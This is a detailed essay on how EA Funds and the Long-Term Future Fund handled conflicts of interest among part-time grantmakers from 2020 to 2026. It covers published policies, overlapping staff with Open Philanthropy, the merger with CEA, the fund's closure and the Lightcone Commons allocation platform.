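Linch remarked in passing that EA Funds, and especially the LTFF, had been known for extreme transparency but was losing that reputation, partly because the funds had chosen other priorities. *EA Structural Reforms*, an undated and unsigned proposal written for funders who had said they wanted to support criticism of the movement, called for "detailed and comprehensive" reporting of conflicts of interest in grantmaking. It listed this among the reforms its writer was fairly sure about, and recommended hiring someone full-time to work out the options. It also suggested an experiment in which randomly chosen members of the movement would evaluate an existing funding committee's decisions, which would have let outsiders check grants as well as read about them. But the proposal didn't specify what a conflict report should contain or how it would protect applicants'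 privacy, which had been the main difficulty in 2020.

On 9 February 2023, Jeff Kaufman (2023) made a more modest request in *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public*. He asked organisations that already had a policy to put it online, as the Hewlett, Carnegie and Gates foundations did. People worried about conflicts in the movement could then see which rules existed, other organisations could borrow from them, and anyone uneasy about a particular situation could check what should have happened. He found that EA Funds' website repeatedly mentioned its conflict of interest policy without linking to it. The only text he could find was on the forum, where a manager had linked a document with that title in 2020 and Vollmer had posted the beta version in 2022.

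Kaufman said he would write to the organisations and ask. Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities, the think tank where Linch worked, posted its policies for staff and board members within hours. He expected the real value to come from detecting conflicts and enforcing the rules, not from a document that nobody understood or followed.

Parikh's account of partial recusals tends to support Wildeford, since the text alone would have given a misleading picture of EA Funds. But publication can also help with enforcement. Kaufman skimmed the documents and noticed that the one for board members seemed to cover only financial conflicts. He couldn't tell from the other when two employees had to report that they were dating. Wildeford replied that a separate policy dealt with relationships and summarised it, and the whole exchange took less than four hours.

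Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, shared its policy a month later, and a reader soon asked how it applied the section on relationships between directors and staff. GiveWell had published its rules on workplace relationships by the start of April. In April 2024 an Open Philanthropy employee linked to a summary of its policy. EA Funds did not reply in the thread.

Nathan Young, a former civil servant, wanted the policies published but warned that a general duty of openness creates a lot of busywork, as he had seen with Britain's Freedom of Information Act. Jason, who had also worked in government, answered that posting a policy once every few years was not a heavy demand. Jason's point seems right for EA Funds, because the text of its policy was already public in a forum comment. Linking to it would have taken a few minutes and revealed no private information.

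### Julia Wise's guidance for grantmakers

The most detailed advice came from inside CEA. Julia Wise (2023) wrote *COI policies for grantmakers* in July and posted it in November as part of a project on reforms in the movement. She began by arguing that ordinary workplace policies deal with matters such as a contract for your brother's company or a romance with a colleague, and are not designed for someone whose whole social circle sees them as a person who can hand out money.

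She wanted the rules to cover part-time and volunteer grantmakers as well as full-time ones, and thought they could also be useful for people whom funders regularly ask about applicants. Her list of ties to consider included several that Vollmer's examples had left out, such as ties to landlords and tenants, people who owe the grantmaker money, competitors, and people the grantmaker has often argued with online. She suggested that grantmakers who wanted privacy could say they had a conflict without describing it. Those unsure whether a tie required recusal should ideally have someone to ask in confidence, as employees might ask a human resources department.

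Wise was more lenient than EA Funds about friends and housemates. She suggested that they should disclose the tie but not have to recuse themselves, whereas Vollmer's text made recusal the default for housemates and close friends. She also saw good reasons to use a conflicted person's knowledge, and suggested letting them share information and opinions without voting on the final decision. This is close to the partial recusal Parikh had described.

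She was stricter about relationships after a grant, advising grantmakers not to ask out or date anyone they had granted money to. She allowed a possible exception once some time had passed and one of the two had changed roles, so that the funding relationship no longer mattered. If a conflict developed, the grantmaker or the programme should tell the grantee that someone else would decide on any future applications. The purpose was to keep people from starting or staying in a relationship because it might affect their chances of funding.

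Neither Habryka's draft nor Vollmer's policy had dealt with this. Both covered ties a manager had when an application came in, and so protected the decision more than the applicant. Neither would have forbidden the 2019 case Habryka described, in which a manager began dating a potential grantee after the votes were final. Wise's rule would have forbidden it if the fund had made the grant. Her rule also addresses the pressure on a grantee who expects to apply again, which a manager's later recusal would only partly relieve if the grantee didn't know about the recusal.

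Young questioned whether a seat on a grantee's board should lead to recusal, since he had heard that funders elsewhere often take such seats to keep some control over their money. Kaufman agreed that this was fine when the funder had placed its own employee on the board. He thought it was different when a charity applied to a fund for the first time and one of the charity's board members happened to work for the fund. In that case, he thought the fund should always disclose the connection and that recusal would often be a good idea.

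### Whether EA Funds published a final version

In May 2022, Ofer asked whether a polished policy was still coming. Parikh answered that the beta version was the most recent one, and that he intended to put a polished version on the website at some point but did not know when he would have time. Nine months later, Kaufman could not find a polished version.

Wise thought funders should ideally make a policy public, or at least explain it to potential grantees, so that grantees could recognise when someone wasn't following it. Her first example was an "EA Funds policy", with no date or version. This may have been Vollmer's comment or the older document that Kaufman had found, but not Habryka's draft, which she listed separately, so the label alone is not evidence of a newer text.

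There is no sign that the polished version was ever published. EA Funds' help page on grants to its parent charity cites the policy by name but doesn't reproduce it. The page's rule against advocating for a grant is weaker than the default in Vollmer's text, which also kept managers from voting. An applicant who wanted to know whether a manager with a tie to them could vote on their grant would have found one answer in a forum comment, a different one in Parikh's reply to Ofer, and no clear answer on the fund's website.

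## Managers with other employers, and the closing of the Long-Term Future Fund, 2020–2026

Nearly everyone who chose grants for the LTFF had a main job elsewhere. The managers in 2020 were volunteers. By 2025 most grantmakers at EA Funds were part-time contractors, and only two people worked there full-time. CEA's 2020 draft policy would have kept managers out of decisions about grants to their own employers, but it did not cover managers whose employers gave money to the fund. By early 2022 the LTFF's chair worked for one of the fund's donors.

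### Who worked where

In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal (2023) estimated that managers generally spent three to ten hours a week on the fund, and perhaps less by the time she was stepping down as chair. Those who left usually wanted to put their other work first. *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, Parikh and colleagues, 2023), published later the same month, includes short biographies of four team members. The overlaps below are documented in these two posts and the fund's earlier announcements.

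| Manager | Time at the LTFF | Documented work elsewhere in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Asya Bergal | From June 2020; chair from February 2021, due to step down in October 2023 | Contractor at AI Impacts in 2020; Open Philanthropy from April 2021 |
| Oliver Habryka | Manager by 2019 and still one in 2026 | Head of LessWrong and later of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs it |
| Linch Zhang | From January 2022 | Rethink Priorities |
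| Adam Gleave | From 2020; left before August 2023 | Graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2020 |
| Helen Toner | Manager in December 2020; left before August 2023 | None |
| Evan Hubinger | Joined after June 2020; left before August 2023 | None |
| Thomas Larsen, Lawrence Chan | On the team in August 2023 | None |

"None" means only that these posts name no employer. Gleave went on to lead the safety research group FAR AI, but without the date he left the fund, it is unclear whether he did both at once. For the same reason, it is unclear whether the two people with ties to leading AI companies held those roles while at the fund. Toner joined OpenAI's board in September 2021, and Hubinger became a researcher at Anthropic.

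An overlap would have mattered even if neither company applied for a grant, because the LTFF paid for research and policy work on the dangers of advanced AI, some of which could help or embarrass the companies building it. CEA's draft covered grants to a manager's own organisation but not grants to that organisation's critics.

### Why the fund wanted people with other jobs

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh (2026) explained that the fund had chosen to rely largely on people who spent most of their time doing what they wanted grantees to do, such as technical research, policy work or running organisations. He thought full-time grantmakers had too little contact with that work, rarely understood any one area deeply enough to back a promising idea that others overlooked, and found it hard to change course because of their past commitments.

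Linch made a similar argument in 2023 about choosing a new chair. He thought a technical field needs funders who can follow developments in it, even if they are not its best scientists. He also wanted a chair who would put the common good ahead of personal gain, and named conflicts of interest as one of the tests. He ranked this trait below technical knowledge, reliability and judgement because he expected most people with those qualities to be honest enough as well.

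As Habryka had said in 2020, such people are also the most likely to have ties to applicants. Rebecca Kagan, a former LTFF manager, wrote in a comment on Bergal's post that managers were very busy and had little guidance but a fair amount of power, so they relied on their own networks and on other people's impressions. She said that applicants they had heard of were much more likely to get money, and that managers were also more likely to rely on Open Philanthropy's opinion of a person or organisation.

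Kagan had left because of her duties on the board of Effective Ventures, the parent charity, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. She didn't return, partly because she had become sceptical of a system that moved money mostly within existing social circles with relatively little supervision. She wanted EA Funds to hire managers with more time and less expertise.

Bergal had doubts about both models. She was not convinced that people doing good research should also take on grantmaking, and this doubt had made her a poor recruiter. But when she worked with evaluators she considered weaker, she did not know how much to trust their summaries and felt she had to read the whole application herself.

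In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. By then most applications went to a single manager, with Bergal as a second reviewer. She described a change from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". Habryka's case for letting managers vote on applicants they had ties to had depended on colleagues who could object. That safeguard had weakened, because far fewer colleagues now looked at each grant.

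Donors could also see less because Bergal had stopped requiring detailed grant reports and had let some grantees stay out of the public record. She thought this gave the fund access to better grants, which may be true, but outsiders could not check the unreported grants for ties to fund managers. Those grants made up 11% of the money the fund recommended between January 2022 and April 2023.

### The separation from Open Philanthropy

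On 2 August 2023, the day Bergal's reflections appeared, *EA Funds organisational update* (Parikh, 2023) announced that EA Funds and Open Philanthropy would become more separate. Over the previous year, Open Philanthropy had provided a substantial part of the budgets of the LTFF and the EAIF and paid all of EA Funds' operating costs. An undated Open Philanthropy entry lists $7,783,000 over two years for the two funds to give away.

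EA Funds and Open Philanthropy also had overlapping staff. Max Daniel, who had chaired the EAIF since mid-2021, joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022, in the same team as Bergal. Claire Zabel supervised both of them there. She also sat on the board of EA Funds' parent charity and met Parikh regularly to advise him. Under the 2022 policy, a chair with a conflict was supposed to go to the head of EA Funds, Parikh, who was taking advice from the chairs' supervisor at Open Philanthropy, which funded his organisation.

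Parikh did not suggest that this had led to bad grants. His reasons were about independence. After FTX's collapse closed the FTX Future Fund, another large funder in the field, he and Open Philanthropy became keener on a visibly separate grantmaker. He hoped that small projects would depend less on one funder, that people would be more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and that EA Funds could back work Open Philanthropy found less promising. Open Philanthropy's staff had approached him with the first proposals.

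Daniel stepped down that day, and Bergal planned to do so in October. Parikh would report to a different board member. EA Funds said it was unlikely to let anyone working at Open Philanthropy chair a fund again, but added in a footnote that readers should not treat this as a strong commitment. When a commenter on *EA Funds organisational update* welcomed an end to all shared staff, another pointed out that the plan covered only chairs, so an ordinary manager could still hold both jobs.

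Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grant with a match. For six months it would give $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund, so each fund needed $1.75 million in donations to receive the full amount. It would not match any donor who gave the two funds a combined total of more than $5 million a year, or who seemed to give the wider field more than $20 million. Zabel explained that the funds might otherwise become more dependent on existing major donors.

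By 21 December the LTFF had used up its match. The EAIF had used $1.3 million and was not expected to reach the limit before the offer ended. The match gave ordinary donors more say over how much Open Philanthropy paid, but required the funds to keep operating broadly as before, an odd condition for a grant meant to make them independent.

One long-standing donor commented that the EAIF and LTFF had looked like a slush fund that Open Philanthropy and the parent charity used to give money to friends. The donor later added that this might be outdated or unfair to the LTFF and, when asked for examples of bad pandemic grants, offered to discuss them only in private. The donor also believed that EA Funds had no real system for preventing conflicts. It did have one, but this was an easy mistake to make because the rules were still in an old forum comment.

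By April 2025 Open Philanthropy no longer paid for the grants themselves, but the separation was never complete. Good Ventures' *EA Funds* (2025) lists another $602,000 in January 2025, which Open Philanthropy recommended for operating expenses, mainly salaries. That is not far below the roughly $700,000 that Parikh had given as a year's operating costs in 2023.

### The EAIF's grant to Lightcone

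In October 2024 the EAIF granted $250,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka runs. Habryka was a manager at the LTFF, which shared staff with the EAIF. Linch Zhang, Parikh (the interim chair) and colleagues (2024) reported on the EAIF's grants up to the end of March 2024 in *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund March 2024*. Zhang and Parikh also worked with Habryka at the LTFF.

Lightcone's grant was large for the EAIF. The categories in that report add up to about $1.3 million across 41 grants in nine and a half months. Lightcone's grant was about eight times the average for that earlier period and equal to nearly a fifth of the total.

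If Linch and Parikh were still choosing the EAIF's grants in October, they were deciding whether to fund a colleague's employer. The 2022 policy made recusal the default for close work relationships, but it is debatable whether serving on the same part-time committee counts, especially since, according to Bergal, its members rarely dealt with each other. If both had recused themselves, the EAIF would have made the decision without its interim chair and the person who wrote most of its report.

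EA Funds' *Grants Database* lets readers filter grants by fund, date, recipient and size, but not by the managers who approved them. There is no known public record of who decided on the Lightcone grant or of any recusal. Managers had no duty to disclose recusals, so the lack of a record is consistent with either a careful process or none.

### The merger with CEA

In April 2025, Parikh, Robinson and Howie announced in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (2025) that EA Funds would rejoin CEA, which it had left at the end of 2020. Effective Ventures was winding down, and the two projects planned to leave it on 1 July as one organisation under CEA's name. EA Funds made tens of millions of dollars' worth of complicated international grants with very few operations staff, and Parikh, Robinson and Howie doubted it would do as well alone.

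This brought back the old problem of a fund being housed by an organisation that might apply to it for grants. The plan addressed the most obvious form of the problem by ruling out grants for CEA's operating costs, which the EAIF had previously helped pay. Money given to each fund would stay with that fund. CEA would review the managers' recommendations for legal compliance, much as Effective Ventures had done.

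Parikh and colleagues admitted that grantmakers inside CEA might favour its interests in ways they could not fully eliminate or correct for, and that projects competing with CEA might find it harder to get money. They said their common goal was a better world, not to protect CEA from competition. But the announcement offered no separate procedure for applications from competitors.

The clearest sign of CEA's influence on the LTFF came in 2026, when Parikh wrote that many of the grants he was most excited about were legally awkward or risky for CEA's reputation, such as grants to individuals, to companies or for work close to politics. Over time he had begun to choose which grants to consider based on what CEA could handle. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to work under it. No recusal rule could have helped, since every manager worked within the same charity.

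### The end of the LTFF

Parikh announced the LTFF's closing on 11 August 2026, and the forum's page on its successor, the *Transformative AI Fund* (2026), confirms the date. Since 2017 the LTFF had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. Other funders now supported many of the same kinds of projects, and the managers, whose outside work had qualified them to run the fund, had other things to do that they considered more valuable. Parikh's example was Lightcone Commons, a funding platform Habryka had just started.

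Parikh did not want a new team to use the LTFF's name, because he thought the fund's record reflected the judgement of particular people. The managers applied the same reasoning to the remaining balance of about $3.7 million. They kept control of about $2.8 million, which would go to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through the first Lightcone Commons round. The other $0.9 million, approximately, would be a seed grant for the Transformative AI Fund.

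One reason to keep the old managers in charge was that donors had given the money to be spent on their judgement. Parikh also argued that the plan would let them finish without lowering their standards. But it meant that most of the fund's last money would pass through a platform run by one of its managers.

### How Lightcone Commons allocates money

Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. He tentatively listed $10 million from Jaan Tallinn (provided that others gave another $10 million), about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, and about $2 million each from the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which Parikh also directs. Without the LTFF, the other listed funders would still have met Tallinn's condition.

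Evaluators read applications and rank the projects in the order they would fund them, including how much each should get before the next becomes a better use of money. Funders can rank the projects themselves or rank the evaluators whose judgement they want to follow. If several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose the LTFF has $2 million, another funder has $10 million, and both want a project to get $120,000. The LTFF pays $20,000 and the other funder pays the rest. If the other funder would go up to $150,000, it covers the last $30,000 alone.

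On Commons, nobody can veto another funder's grant. Habryka wanted people with very different views to be able to use the platform, but in 2020 the veto had been one of his main answers to the risk of favouritism. Commons instead relies on funders being able to stop following evaluators they distrust. Funders can see all applications and, by default, every evaluator's ranking, though evaluators may limit who reads their reasons.

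That check is weak for the LTFF's share. The managers deciding how to spend the LTFF's money were meant to watch the evaluators, but two of them, Parikh and Habryka, were also evaluators in the first round. Lightcone's staff also gave every application an initial rating of one to five stars, and a commenter asked whether these ratings would steer money towards the staff's own preferences.

In his launch post, Habryka asks evaluators to do basic checks against fraud but sets no conflict of interest rule, and he doesn't say whether they may rank friends, former colleagues or their own organisations. Several evaluators, including Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, worked for organisations that could plausibly apply. Habryka personally chose any evaluator whom a funder had not brought in. One evaluator, Zvi Mowshowitz, praised the platform as an excellent idea in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*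 and told readers he would take part.

### The waived fees

Commons normally adds a 3% fee for the platform and a 2% fee for the evaluators. Lightcone agreed to waive both on the LTFF's contribution to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest. The waiver was worth about $140,000 if the whole $2.8 million went through Commons, or $100,000 on the $2 million that Habryka listed.

A commenter on Parikh's post called the waiver a good move but thought it did not address the larger problem of bias in who gets the money. The commenter expected many recipients to be friends and former colleagues of the LTFF managers or Lightcone staff choosing them, because the field is so small, and considered this inevitable and acceptable as long as people recognised it.

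The commenter was right about the proportions, since the fees were at most 5% of the money, whereas a bias towards acquaintances could affect all of it. Even with the fees waived, Lightcone benefited because its new platform gained an established fund as a participant and many applications, which the LTFF shared where applicants had agreed. Parikh wrote that the managers had discussed what to do with the balance, but he did not say whether Habryka took part in choosing his own platform.

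The managers could have said who would step aside for which applicants, or had someone without ties review the grants to people they knew. Lowe Lundin, the head of the Transformative AI Fund, was due to make recommendations on the LTFF's share. This could have been a partial outside check, but the old managers kept the final decision.

Habryka planned to announce the first recommendations by 23 October 2026. There is no readily available list of the results. To settle the commenter's point, readers would need to know who the recipients were, which evaluators had backed each project, and how those evaluators knew the people behind it.

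### A full-time successor

By contrast, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes a full-time team making early-stage grants, typically of $10,000 to $150,000. Lundin was hiring a full-time colleague to work on grants with him, while Parikh stayed on as an adviser.

Full-time staff are less likely to have a second employer among the applicants or donors, and they have more time to vet applicants they don't know. They can still have conflicts of interest involving friends and former employers. Lundin had co-founded Impact Academy, a training organisation now called SteadRise, and had led AI grantmaking at another foundation. He also works for CEA, so the conflict that Parikh and his colleagues acknowledged in the merger plan remains.

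The new fund planned quarterly reports with totals by cause and grant size and a selection of detailed write-ups. Grants too sensitive to list individually would still count towards the totals. This would restore much of the openness the LTFF had given up, but the plan did not mention reporting conflicts or recusals. The selected write-ups might also leave out the grants affected by a conflict of interest.

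Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the charity, which assesses funds for donors, had relied on the LTFF since 2023 but would not extend its judgement of the LTFF to a new team with a different scope. It planned to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, once there were grants to assess.
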